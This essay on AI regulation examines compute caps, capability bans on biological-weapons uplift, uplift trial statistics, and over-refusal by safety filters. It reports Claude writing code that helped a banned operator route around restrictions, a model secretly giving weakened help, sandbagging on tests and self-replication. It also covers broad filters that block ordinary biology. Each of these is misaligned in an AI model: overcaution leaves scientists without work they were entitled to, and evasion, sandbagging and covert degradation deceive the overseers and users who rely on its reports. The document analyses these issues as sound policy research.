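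Critics also worry that developers will deliberately keep models just under the compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who thinks the EU's threshold encourages companies to fit models under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". Nvidia similarly designed chips for China to fit under US export limits. Heim and Koessler consider a compute threshold harder to evade, because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. That holds only as long as the developer's methods stay the same, and distillation or longer reasoning can make up much of the lost capability. Because these methods also save a lot of money, it would be difficult to prove that a developer had used them to avoid the law.

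Pistillo and Villalobos propose adjusting the compute count for techniques that save compute. If a developer distilled a model, for instance, a regulator would allow for savings of up to ten times. This would probably make the line more accurate, but regulators would have to decide how much each technique had saved, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates rest on experiments that weren't designed to measure this. An early draft of SB 1047 was broader, covering any model likely to perform as well on common tests as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. That would have accounted for both better algorithms and distillation, but developers could no longer have determined whether the law applied just by counting operations. The final bill went back to fixed figures for compute and cost.

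### When the number becomes a cap

Some campaigners want governments to ban training above a set amount of compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025 with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries in enforcing it. MIRI wants to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until people know how to do so safely. The treaty limits compute because the two countries don't trust each other and inspectors can keep track of chips. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a much higher limit, 10^27 FLOP, in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*.

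The lower cap would forbid training many ordinary models. In the table, the DeepSeek-V3 figure comes from the formula and the others come from Epoch.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10^24? | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | No | No | No |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
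| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the smallest of these models is below 10^24. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models that are safe, so patients and programmers wouldn't lose the tools they have. But nobody could train a successor on the same scale, even for translation or teaching. Aguirre's cap would allow everything in the table. But if the largest training runs have kept growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, as Epoch assumed in its median scenario, the biggest runs of 2026 would exceed his cap too.

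A cap of 10^24 FLOP is a very poor way to pick out dangerous models, because people have used models well above it for years without a catastrophe. But its supporters want to stop the whole field from advancing, and they think nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce something uncontrollable. They set the limit far below the point of danger to leave a safety margin, and they accept that it will forbid harmless models. Heim and Koessler's system relies on tests to release harmless models from unnecessary restrictions, but under a cap developers can't train the model at all, so there is nothing to test.

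Whether a cap justifies that sacrifice depends mostly on how likely superhuman AI is to kill everyone, and people disagree enormously about that. The thousandfold gap between the two proposed limits weakens the case for a cap, because it suggests that nobody can yet derive the right number from evidence about danger. GAO made the same criticism of the limit on supercomputers.

Under-inclusion is the bigger problem for supporters of a cap, because better algorithms keep making the permitted models more capable. If algorithmic efficiency has doubled every nine months since GPT-4 came out 45 months ago, 10^24 FLOP now achieves what took 3.2 × 10^25 then, which is more than GPT-4 used. To hold capability steady for another 45 months, governments would have to lower the cap to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Three or four A100 chips could reach that in a year, and inspectors would be very unlikely to find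 them all.

MIRI's draft therefore also prohibits research that brings superhuman AI closer, including work on better training methods. Aguirre adds a limit on how fast anyone may run a model, which would restrict the extra computation a model can use while answering. These additions close gaps, but inspectors can't detect new ideas by counting chips, and a faster way to train a medical model may also work for any other model.

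## Can a law ban a capability, such as help with biological weapons?

A capability ban is more directly tied to the danger than a limit on training compute is. A legislature could forbid anyone to release a model that significantly helps people make a biological weapon, however little compute was used to train it. Such a ban is much harder to apply than to write, because deciding whether a model violates it requires comparing what people achieve with the model to what they would have achieved without it.

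A law that limits biological uplift would have to specify at least five things:

- whose ability the model raises, such as a student's or a virologist's
- which task it helps with, such as answering questions, writing a plan or working in a laboratory
- what people would otherwise use, such as a search engine or an older AI model
- how large the increase has to be
- whether testers try the model with its safeguards on or off

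### What the companies' thresholds say

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have written thresholds of this kind for their own models. Crossing one mainly triggers stronger safeguards, after which the company usually sells the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and deploy, such weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The higher one covers AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that new kinds of weapon require.

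OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It rates a model "Critical" if the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the engineering itself once connected to the right equipment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its critical level at a model that "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

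| Threshold | Whose ability | Task | Compared with | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Not stated | "Significantly" |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team | Design and deploy a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | For example, the best AI of 2023 | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist |
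| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model alone | Develop a new threat, or make a known or new one unaided | Not stated | Enough to make it possible |
| Google, critical level | People with low to medium resources | Google's reference scenarios | No generative AI | Enough to add severe expected harm |

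Because of these differences, a model that helped novices make a weapon but not use one could exceed OpenAI's High threshold but not Anthropic's.

The choice of comparison matters even more. Under OpenAI's 2021 baseline, a new model can count as dangerous even if dozens of others already give the same help, and banning it would then protect almost nobody. But comparing each model only with its current rivals would let the danger grow gradually. If every release gives 20% more help than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the help roughly doubles after four releases (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Google uses both comparisons, first measuring capability against a world without generative AI, then considering what other public models offer when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

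None of the thresholds specifies in numbers how much help is too much. A ratio alone wouldn't be enough, because doubling a success rate of 1 in 10 adds one success for every ten attempts, while doubling a rate of 1 in 10,000 adds one for every 10,000. Google's "expected harm" accounts for this, but someone has to estimate the harm, and Google DeepMind called its estimates "highly uncertain" in its safety report on the model Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

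A company can use words like "meaningful" in its own policy because it interprets the policy and can rewrite it. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and one in May revised the threshold for new weapons. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework. A court can't rewrite a statute. If a law banned "meaningful" help, judges would be applying a standard, even though campaigners might call the ban a red line.

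Safeguards complicate the question further. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested several versions of an OpenAI model before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with the separate safety classifiers switched off, that rarely refused requests in one sensitive test. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test, as had every version with the full public safeguards.

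A law that tested the model with safeguards off could ban a product that no customer can misuse. Testing with safeguards on would miss the danger that someone might later bypass them or steal the model. Testing with safeguards off makes more sense for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest method is a knowledge test, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which contains difficult questions about solving practical problems in virology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on it. Anyone can repeat such a test on a new model within hours, which would suit a bright-line rule well. But the test measures what the model knows, not how much it would help a beginner, who may not know what to ask or may fail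 to notice a wrong answer.

In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help out of a model and then judge what they obtained. This is a good way to discover that a danger exists. It gives a regulator much less to go on when the question is how far the model helps a typical novice, because there is usually no comparison group, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, point out. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

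A controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers split novices into groups, give the AI to only some of the groups, and compare the results. These trials are slow and expensive, and researchers can't let participants build a real weapon, so participants work on harmless stand-ins or write plans that experts grade.

A newer kind of test has no human participants. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a simulation that tested how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do by itself on three harmless organisms. This is relevant to the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold about models that need no human help, but it provides little evidence about what a novice could do with the same model.

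### What the trials found

The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and worked on tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

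Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the result, is 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut people's chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

The trial was inconclusive mainly because the work was harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

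Other results from the trial suggest that AI may have helped modestly. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (69% against 55%) and a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

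On computer-based tasks, AI made a far larger difference. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests with a comparable expert score. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the full benefit of the AI.

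Both trials used models from the same period, with some overlap. Those models would clearly violate a ban on twofold uplift in answering questions, but nobody could say whether they would violate the same ban for laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

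Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had 527 people write attack plans for invented scenarios, 139 of them in biology. Some used an AI model from the start, some never used it, and some wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

The researchers counted an increase as "material" only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Biology plans showed no material increase, although experts rated 19% of the AI-assisted ones as reflecting expert-level instruction. Only plans for radiological weapons showed a material increase, and Amazon strengthened the model's safeguards in that area before wider release.

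A much smaller study shows how a company can read too much into a null result. The AI company Reflection had 20 people plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either its own model Beam or the Chinese rival Kimi K3. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

Reflection drew this conclusion despite a significant outlier in the results. Nobody worked with the internet alone, so the trial couldn't measure uplift over ordinary tools. Twenty people is also a small sample. Even if all 20 had failed, the true success rate could have been as high as about 14%.

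### Would a limit of "twofold uplift" work?

Suppose a law forbids releasing any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of completing a harmless test task. The regulator recruits 80 novices and gives half of them the model. Of the 40 with the model, 8 succeed (20%), compared with 4 of the 40 without it (10%), so the ratio is exactly 2.

To find the uncertainty, statisticians work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is

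√(1/8 − 1/40 + 1/4 − 1/40) ≈ 0.57.

The 95% interval for the ratio then runs from 2 × e^(−1.96 × 0.57) to 2 × e^(1.96 × 0.57), or from about 0.65 to 6.1. The model might be making people worse at the task or six times better at it, so the regulator can't tell from the trial whether the true uplift is above or below two.

If a larger trial had 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 1.4 and 2.8. The regulator would then know that the model helps, but not whether it doubles the success rate. Such a trial would need more than five times as many people as Hong and colleagues had, and each of their participants was scheduled to spend 156 hours in the laboratory over eight weeks. During those weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models.

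The law could get around this by specifying how to treat a model when the trial is inconclusive. If it bans a model only when a trial has shown at least twofold uplift, the model in the example is legal. If it bans every model that a trial hasn't shown to be below twofold, the same model is illegal on the same evidence. For any model near the threshold, that choice matters more than the threshold itself. Amazon's rule, which required statistical significance, resolved doubt in the model's favor.

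A capability ban can still be useful, because small trials are good at detecting very large effects. If 30 of the 40 people with the model had succeeded, the ratio would be 7.5, with an interval from about 2.9 to 19, and the regulator could ban the model with some confidence. A ban could work against models that turn beginners into competent practitioners. It would be much less reliable against a model that gives many people a little help, even though the harm from that could add up.

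### Acting when nobody can rule out the danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections it calls ASL-3, including classifiers that block weapons-related material. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that period, a model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold for the stricter ones, so uncertainty about whether a model had reached the threshold was enough to require them.

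Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials had found notable uplift in acquiring a bioweapon, and that this contributed to the decision. They also complain that earlier uplift trials had as few as 8 to 10 participants, too few to settle a close case. OpenAI took a similar step that July. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* reports that the company decided to treat a new product as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that rating.

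This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty when a missed danger could be catastrophic and the precaution causes little disruption. Anthropic aimed its classifiers at long, detailed help with weapons rather than every isolated fact, and acknowledged that they might occasionally block legitimate questions. The disruption can grow quickly, though, as it did with the much wider block on Fable 5.

Restricting models whenever their safety is in doubt shifts a rule's errors towards over-inclusion. Suppose a regulator reviews ten models, two of which are dangerous, and its tests can clear only three of the eight harmless ones. A rule that restricts every model the tests haven't cleared will catch both dangerous models and five harmless ones. Restricting only models proven dangerous will spare all the harmless ones, but if the tests can prove the danger in just one case, the rule will miss the other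 dangerous model.

A trigger would add extra filters to those five harmless models, while a ban would stop anyone from using them. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests how harsh a ban based on doubt could be. People with AI did slightly worse than people without it, but the researchers still couldn't rule out a doubling. If a legislature applied the companies' caution to a ban, it might forbid nearly every leading model because of the limits of the tests.

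The caution sometimes turns out to be justified. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its model Astra. After further testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that the model had crossed that threshold. This is only one case, and it comes from cybersecurity, where testers can watch a model break into practice systems instead of waiting for novices to grow cells.

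Astra also shows that a legislature can't get a real prohibition simply by copying OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until the company has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards and went ahead. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the two models OpenAI launched in November are both rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

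### A compute threshold for biology models

Trials with novices are a poor test of specialised biological models, because these models produce protein or DNA sequences for scientists rather than advice for beginners. President Biden's 2023 order instead set a reporting threshold based on compute, at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

A few models have crossed that line. The Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM had already crossed it when Biden signed the order. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. In 2024 the American company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model whose largest version took about 10^24 FLOP to train. The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. Evo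 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA, which by the same formula took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold was easier to apply than any uplift test, but it was a poor measure of danger. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. A compute count doesn't reflect that precaution, and would be the same for a model trained only on dangerous viruses. The threshold also missed small models that excel at one task. AlphaFold 2, which transformed the prediction of protein structures, was trained with far less than 10^23 FLOP.

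Trump's later policies set no new compute threshold for biological models. His May 2025 order on biological research required officials to revise the federal rules for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, and his AI Action Plan that July proposed that institutions with federal funding buy only from suppliers that screen their customers and orders. Screening moves the check from the model to the later step of buying DNA, so it can work whichever model the buyer used, or if they used none. But screening that relies on lists of known dangerous sequences can miss redesigned ones. The plan also called for the government to test the most advanced models for biological risks.

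### Self-replication and superintelligence

A ban on AI that can copy itself would avoid part of the problem with measuring uplift, because testers need no volunteers or comparison group. They can put a model on a sealed-off computer and repeat the test a hundred times in a day.

A ban on self-replication still requires agreement on what counts. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had created working copies of themselves, Meta's in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%, and declared that AI had crossed a red line. OpenAI's definition is much more demanding. It covers a model that can keep itself running, make copies, prevent people from switching it off and gather what it needs to grow, while committing crimes that together cause severe harm.

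A ban based on the Fudan test would have outlawed models that people worldwide had already downloaded, though there was no sign that the models were spreading by themselves. A ban based on OpenAI's definition might not apply until a model could already escape human control. OpenAI's framework lists this ability only as a research subject, among capabilities that may need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously.

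A model might also deliberately underperform on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework proposes finding ways to overcome this or else assuming a cautiously high score. A regulator who assumed a high score would again accept more over-inclusion to avoid missing a danger.

Superintelligence is harder to define and more dangerous to test. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Read literally, this excludes a system that is far better than any human at hacking, biology and persuasion but mediocre at many other tasks. And if superintelligence is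 as dangerous as the signatories fear, building one to test it would already create the danger the ban is meant to prevent.

One reply from supporters is Aguirre's, in the essay that proposed a limit of 10^27 FLOP. He argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he would allow systems that are strong in only one or two of these. That would spare many useful tools, but a regulator would still have to decide how much autonomy is too much.

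Another reply is to ban the steps that lead to superintelligence. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit AI that can break out of its computing environment and AI that rapidly improves other AI. OpenAI's framework offers a way to measure rapid improvement, since one sign of its Critical level is a model that produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator" because the company would find out only after the acceleration had happened. This delay may be acceptable for a trigger, but it is a serious weakness in a ban meant to prevent the acceleration.

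Some supporters would instead put the burden of proof on developers, as the campaigners for red lines propose. The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, has often compared this to the approval of new medicines. The law then wouldn't need an exact definition of superintelligence, but it would have to specify which systems need approval. The uplift trials suggest that few developers could prove that even a much simpler danger is absent, but supporters want development to stop until someone can.

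MIRI's cap on training compute avoids the testing problem, because inspectors can enforce it without first having a superintelligence to examine.

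## What happens when a whole field is blocked to stop a few dangerous requests?

Anthropic used to draw its biology line much more narrowly. The filter on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, covered only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic meant it to allow general science and teaching. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, the filter could still mistakenly react to the strings of letters and digits that programmers use to label versions of their code, because people sometimes encode requests to get them past a filter.

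Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company's 2025 models were far too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so their filters mostly had to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic could no longer say its newest models were too weak, and it became worried about expert users. Claude Fable 5 outperformed experts on some very complex biological tasks, and an expert working on something new can make requests that all look like ordinary research and never mention a weapon. A filter that looks for weapons would miss those requests, so Anthropic blocked almost all of biology.

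Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until it had a better filter, which it thought would take weeks or months. For most people, the block was better than that delay. Programmers got the new model at once, and biologists got answers from the older Claude Opus 4.8, which they would have been using anyway. A crude ban on one field can let everyone outside that field use a new model sooner, which is a strong argument for it.

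The argument is weaker for professional biologists. Fable's latest version, released five months after the launch, still passes many biology questions to less capable models, so for these users the block has lasted about as long as the delay it replaced, or longer. But a delayed release might have had the same restrictions.

The block also stopped many questions that no weapon maker would need to ask. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 dodges basic biology* reported that Fable handed off even high-school biology questions. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* described sessions that stopped mid-task after a harmless request, and quoted a joke that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

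### Redrawing the filter

Anthropic trains the filter on a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution, for what to block and what to allow. Over several weeks that summer, its staff rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the filter. They then checked that it still caught dangerous requests.

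Anthropic sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless, and clearly benign. The filter blocks all but the last. Anthropic is deliberately over-inclusive, partly because people who want dangerous help try to make their requests look harmless. At launch the margin covered most of ordinary biology. An update on 7 August 2026 made it much smaller, so Fable could explain a blood test or help a doctor with more clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked as dual-use.

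Anthropic has described the effect of the update in two ways. In August it reported that biology "fallbacks", in which Fable passes a question to a weaker model, had dropped by about 85% in its testing. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced Fable's next version, said the filter fired 85% less often on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. The September description excludes a virologist's blocked questions, so she may have noticed no change.

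Neither version shows how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic said only that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Suppose the old filter stopped 10,000 requests a week, 20 of them dangerous, and the new one stops 1,500. Fallbacks fall by 85% regardless of how many of the 20 are still stopped. If all 20 are, the update unblocked only harmless requests. If ten of them now get answers, the update was worth making only if answering a dangerous request does less than 849 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one (8,490 harmless requests unblocked / 10 dangerous ones).

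### Refusing the wrong requests

Outsiders can measure both kinds of error by writing test requests whose danger they already know. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI this way in July, but not Fable 5.

Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks for the test. Of these, 61 are routine analyses adapted from published research, often full of alarming words. One is a request for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The other 46 are invented scenarios with a hidden danger. One of these is a request for help producing a protein whose sequence is in an attached file. Only someone who examines the sequence will discover that the protein is a toxin.

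The researchers ran the models inside software that lets them open files and use tools. They tested each of 16 combinations of model and software three times on every task. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with hidden dangers. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than dangerous ones, and Anthropic's Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both.

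A filter that refuses harmless requests more often than dangerous ones does worse than blocking the same share of requests at random. Suppose 10 in 1,000 requests are dangerous, and the filter refuses 40% of harmless requests and 30% of dangerous ones. It blocks 396 harmless requests and 3 dangerous ones, so about 0.75% of the blocked requests are dangerous. Of the 601 requests it allows, 7 are dangerous, or about 1.2%, so the allowed requests are riskier on average than the blocked ones. Blocking 40% of all requests at random would stop 4 dangerous requests on average, one more than the filter does.

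Wintermute and colleagues think the filters reacted to the wording of the requests. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more dangerous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which stopped a request before the model could look at the attached files. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only 4%.

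The researchers also asked the models to judge whether each task was safe instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the dangerous tasks, up from 13%. The researchers see some promise in this, though they had few unblocked runs to analyse. But in one set-up GPT-5.5 also refused 20% of the routine tasks by its own judgement, so asking it to look for danger may have made it more likely to refuse any task.

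These percentages don't measure how often a filter errs in ordinary use. The routine tasks contained many words that trigger filters, and the dangerous tasks were written to avoid them. But most real users ask about things like cholesterol, and a real attacker may be careless enough to name the pathogen. Biologists wrote the dangerous tasks, not people planning an attack, so the tasks include only the dangers those biologists thought to hide. The researchers have published only two of the tasks, for security reasons, so others can't easily judge how realistic the rest are.

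A company may also want its system to refuse some routine work. The researchers accept this and don't claim that an ideal system would complete every routine task. They have a stake, since the filters interfere with their own work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of them, Patrick Boyle, who called his daily experience of using leading AI for bioengineering "one of frustration".

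Some of the same models did better on another test, Weidener and colleagues' *RefusalBench* (2026). It scores models with Youden's J, the share of dangerous requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A perfect filter scores 1, a coin toss scores 0, and most of the combinations in *BioSecBench-Refusal* would score below 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh for refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests. The two tests disagree about how well filters work, probably largely because they disguise dangerous requests to different degrees, but both suggest that a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety.

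Filters can also improve quickly. LatchBio, which helped build *BioSecBench-Refusal*, later found that Grok 4.6 scored higher than any other model it had tested on a combined measure of refusing disguised dangerous requests and completing routine work.

### Five cases of possible weapons research

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of scientists who had used its models for research that could support biological weapons. It did not claim that any of them meant harm, and it withheld their names and countries. None of the scientists had used Fable. Anthropic believed that no company had made such evidence public before.

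A headline by the physician Céline Gounder, in Gounder (2026), *Anthropic report*, described the cases as five chats that Anthropic had blocked. The filters actually did much less than that:

| Research | What the filter did |
|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
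| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Let Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of venoms, and software to optimise them | Let it through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Let it through |

Anthropic banned accounts in all five cases, but mostly after the work had begun. The filter let the venom and toxin projects through "by design", because it was meant to keep known weapons of mass killing away from novices, and these projects involved skilled researchers working on new molecules. It was under-inclusive only when judged by the wider purpose Anthropic adopted for Fable, which includes stopping state laboratories.

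These cases partly support a broad block. Fable's covers these fields and would probably have stopped the three projects that got through, but it would also have stopped all the similar work that leads to medicines. The venom project itself had the stated goal of finding new painkillers and antidepressants. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that in highly technical areas a filter "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

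The chikungunya case also shows how quickly a blocked user can go elsewhere. The researchers reached Claude through a service that disguised their location. After Anthropic banned the service's accounts in May, the operator regained access within days, then changed the service to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator presented the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

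### Letting verified scientists in

Anthropic's solution is to check who is asking. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Claude Mythos, the same model as Fable but with safeguards adjusted for biological research and drug development. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August. In September, only certain American organisations could use Mythos. By November, life-science researchers could apply for the newest version, though Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* doesn't specify what they must prove. By default, Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which could put off a drug company with an unpatented molecule.

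The approved scientists gain a lot from access to Mythos 5.1. In one trial, it designed proteins to bind to 12 targets, an early step in making many drugs, and outside laboratories tested the results. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10% to 15% that is typical in the field. Fable routes this kind of work to a weaker model.

Many legitimate scientists are still left out. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world. Laboratory heads could qualify by proving their position at a university or non-profit institute, but biologists and chemists who did so were still limited to Opus models. A virology professor in France could prove she was a real scientist and still not get the model her field needed. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar programme for select institutions that have service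 agreements with the company. People without an institution will probably find such programmes hardest to enter, even if their questions are harmless.

Blocked users may be losing less than before. Opus models answer the questions that Fable blocks, and on a protein-design test published in November, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, close to Mythos 5.2's 85.1%. If the weaker model is almost as good, blocked users lose little, but the block also keeps little from an attacker. Ordinary users get Opus with its safeguards on, though, so they may not be able to use all of that ability.

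Identity checks can approve scientists who don't know they are working on weapons. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. They would have passed a check on whether an applicant is an honest, qualified biologist. The check has to cover the institution and what it does with the results, which requires something much closer to a government inspection than a login.

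### The limits that users couldn't see

When Fable blocked a biology question, it told the user. Anthropic had also placed a hidden restriction on requests about building advanced AI, such as the systems used to train large models. Fable still answered these requests, but with deliberately weakened help and no warning. Researchers found this in a paragraph of the 319-page safety document that came with the model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

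Critics attacked the secrecy within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The company apologised a day after the launch and promised to send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 openly, as it did with biology questions.

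Anthropic explained why it had hidden the limits in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. If users can see a filter working, they can keep rewording a request until it passes, so a visible filter has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden filter can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. Anthropic warned that making the limits visible might increase over-inclusion, with more requests wrongly blocked.

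Blocking requests openly was still worth the drawbacks. Users who know that a filter has blocked them can complain, rephrase the question or use another model, but users who unknowingly get a weakened answer may blame their own idea and abandon it, or build on bad advice. The company also loses its best source of information about its mistakes, because users can't report errors they don't notice. Outsiders therefore had almost no way to check the company's claim that the hidden filter made very few errors.

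### From a company's filter to a law

A legislature could copy Anthropic's first step by banning AI help with a whole field, but it would find narrowing the ban much harder. Anthropic reversed the hidden limits in about a day and redrew the biology filter in under nine weeks, even though a government order took the model off the market for part of that time. But for a time, every increase in the supercomputer limit had to wait six months. Launching with a very broad block was reasonable largely because Anthropic expected to narrow it soon, whereas the same block in a statute could easily last for years.

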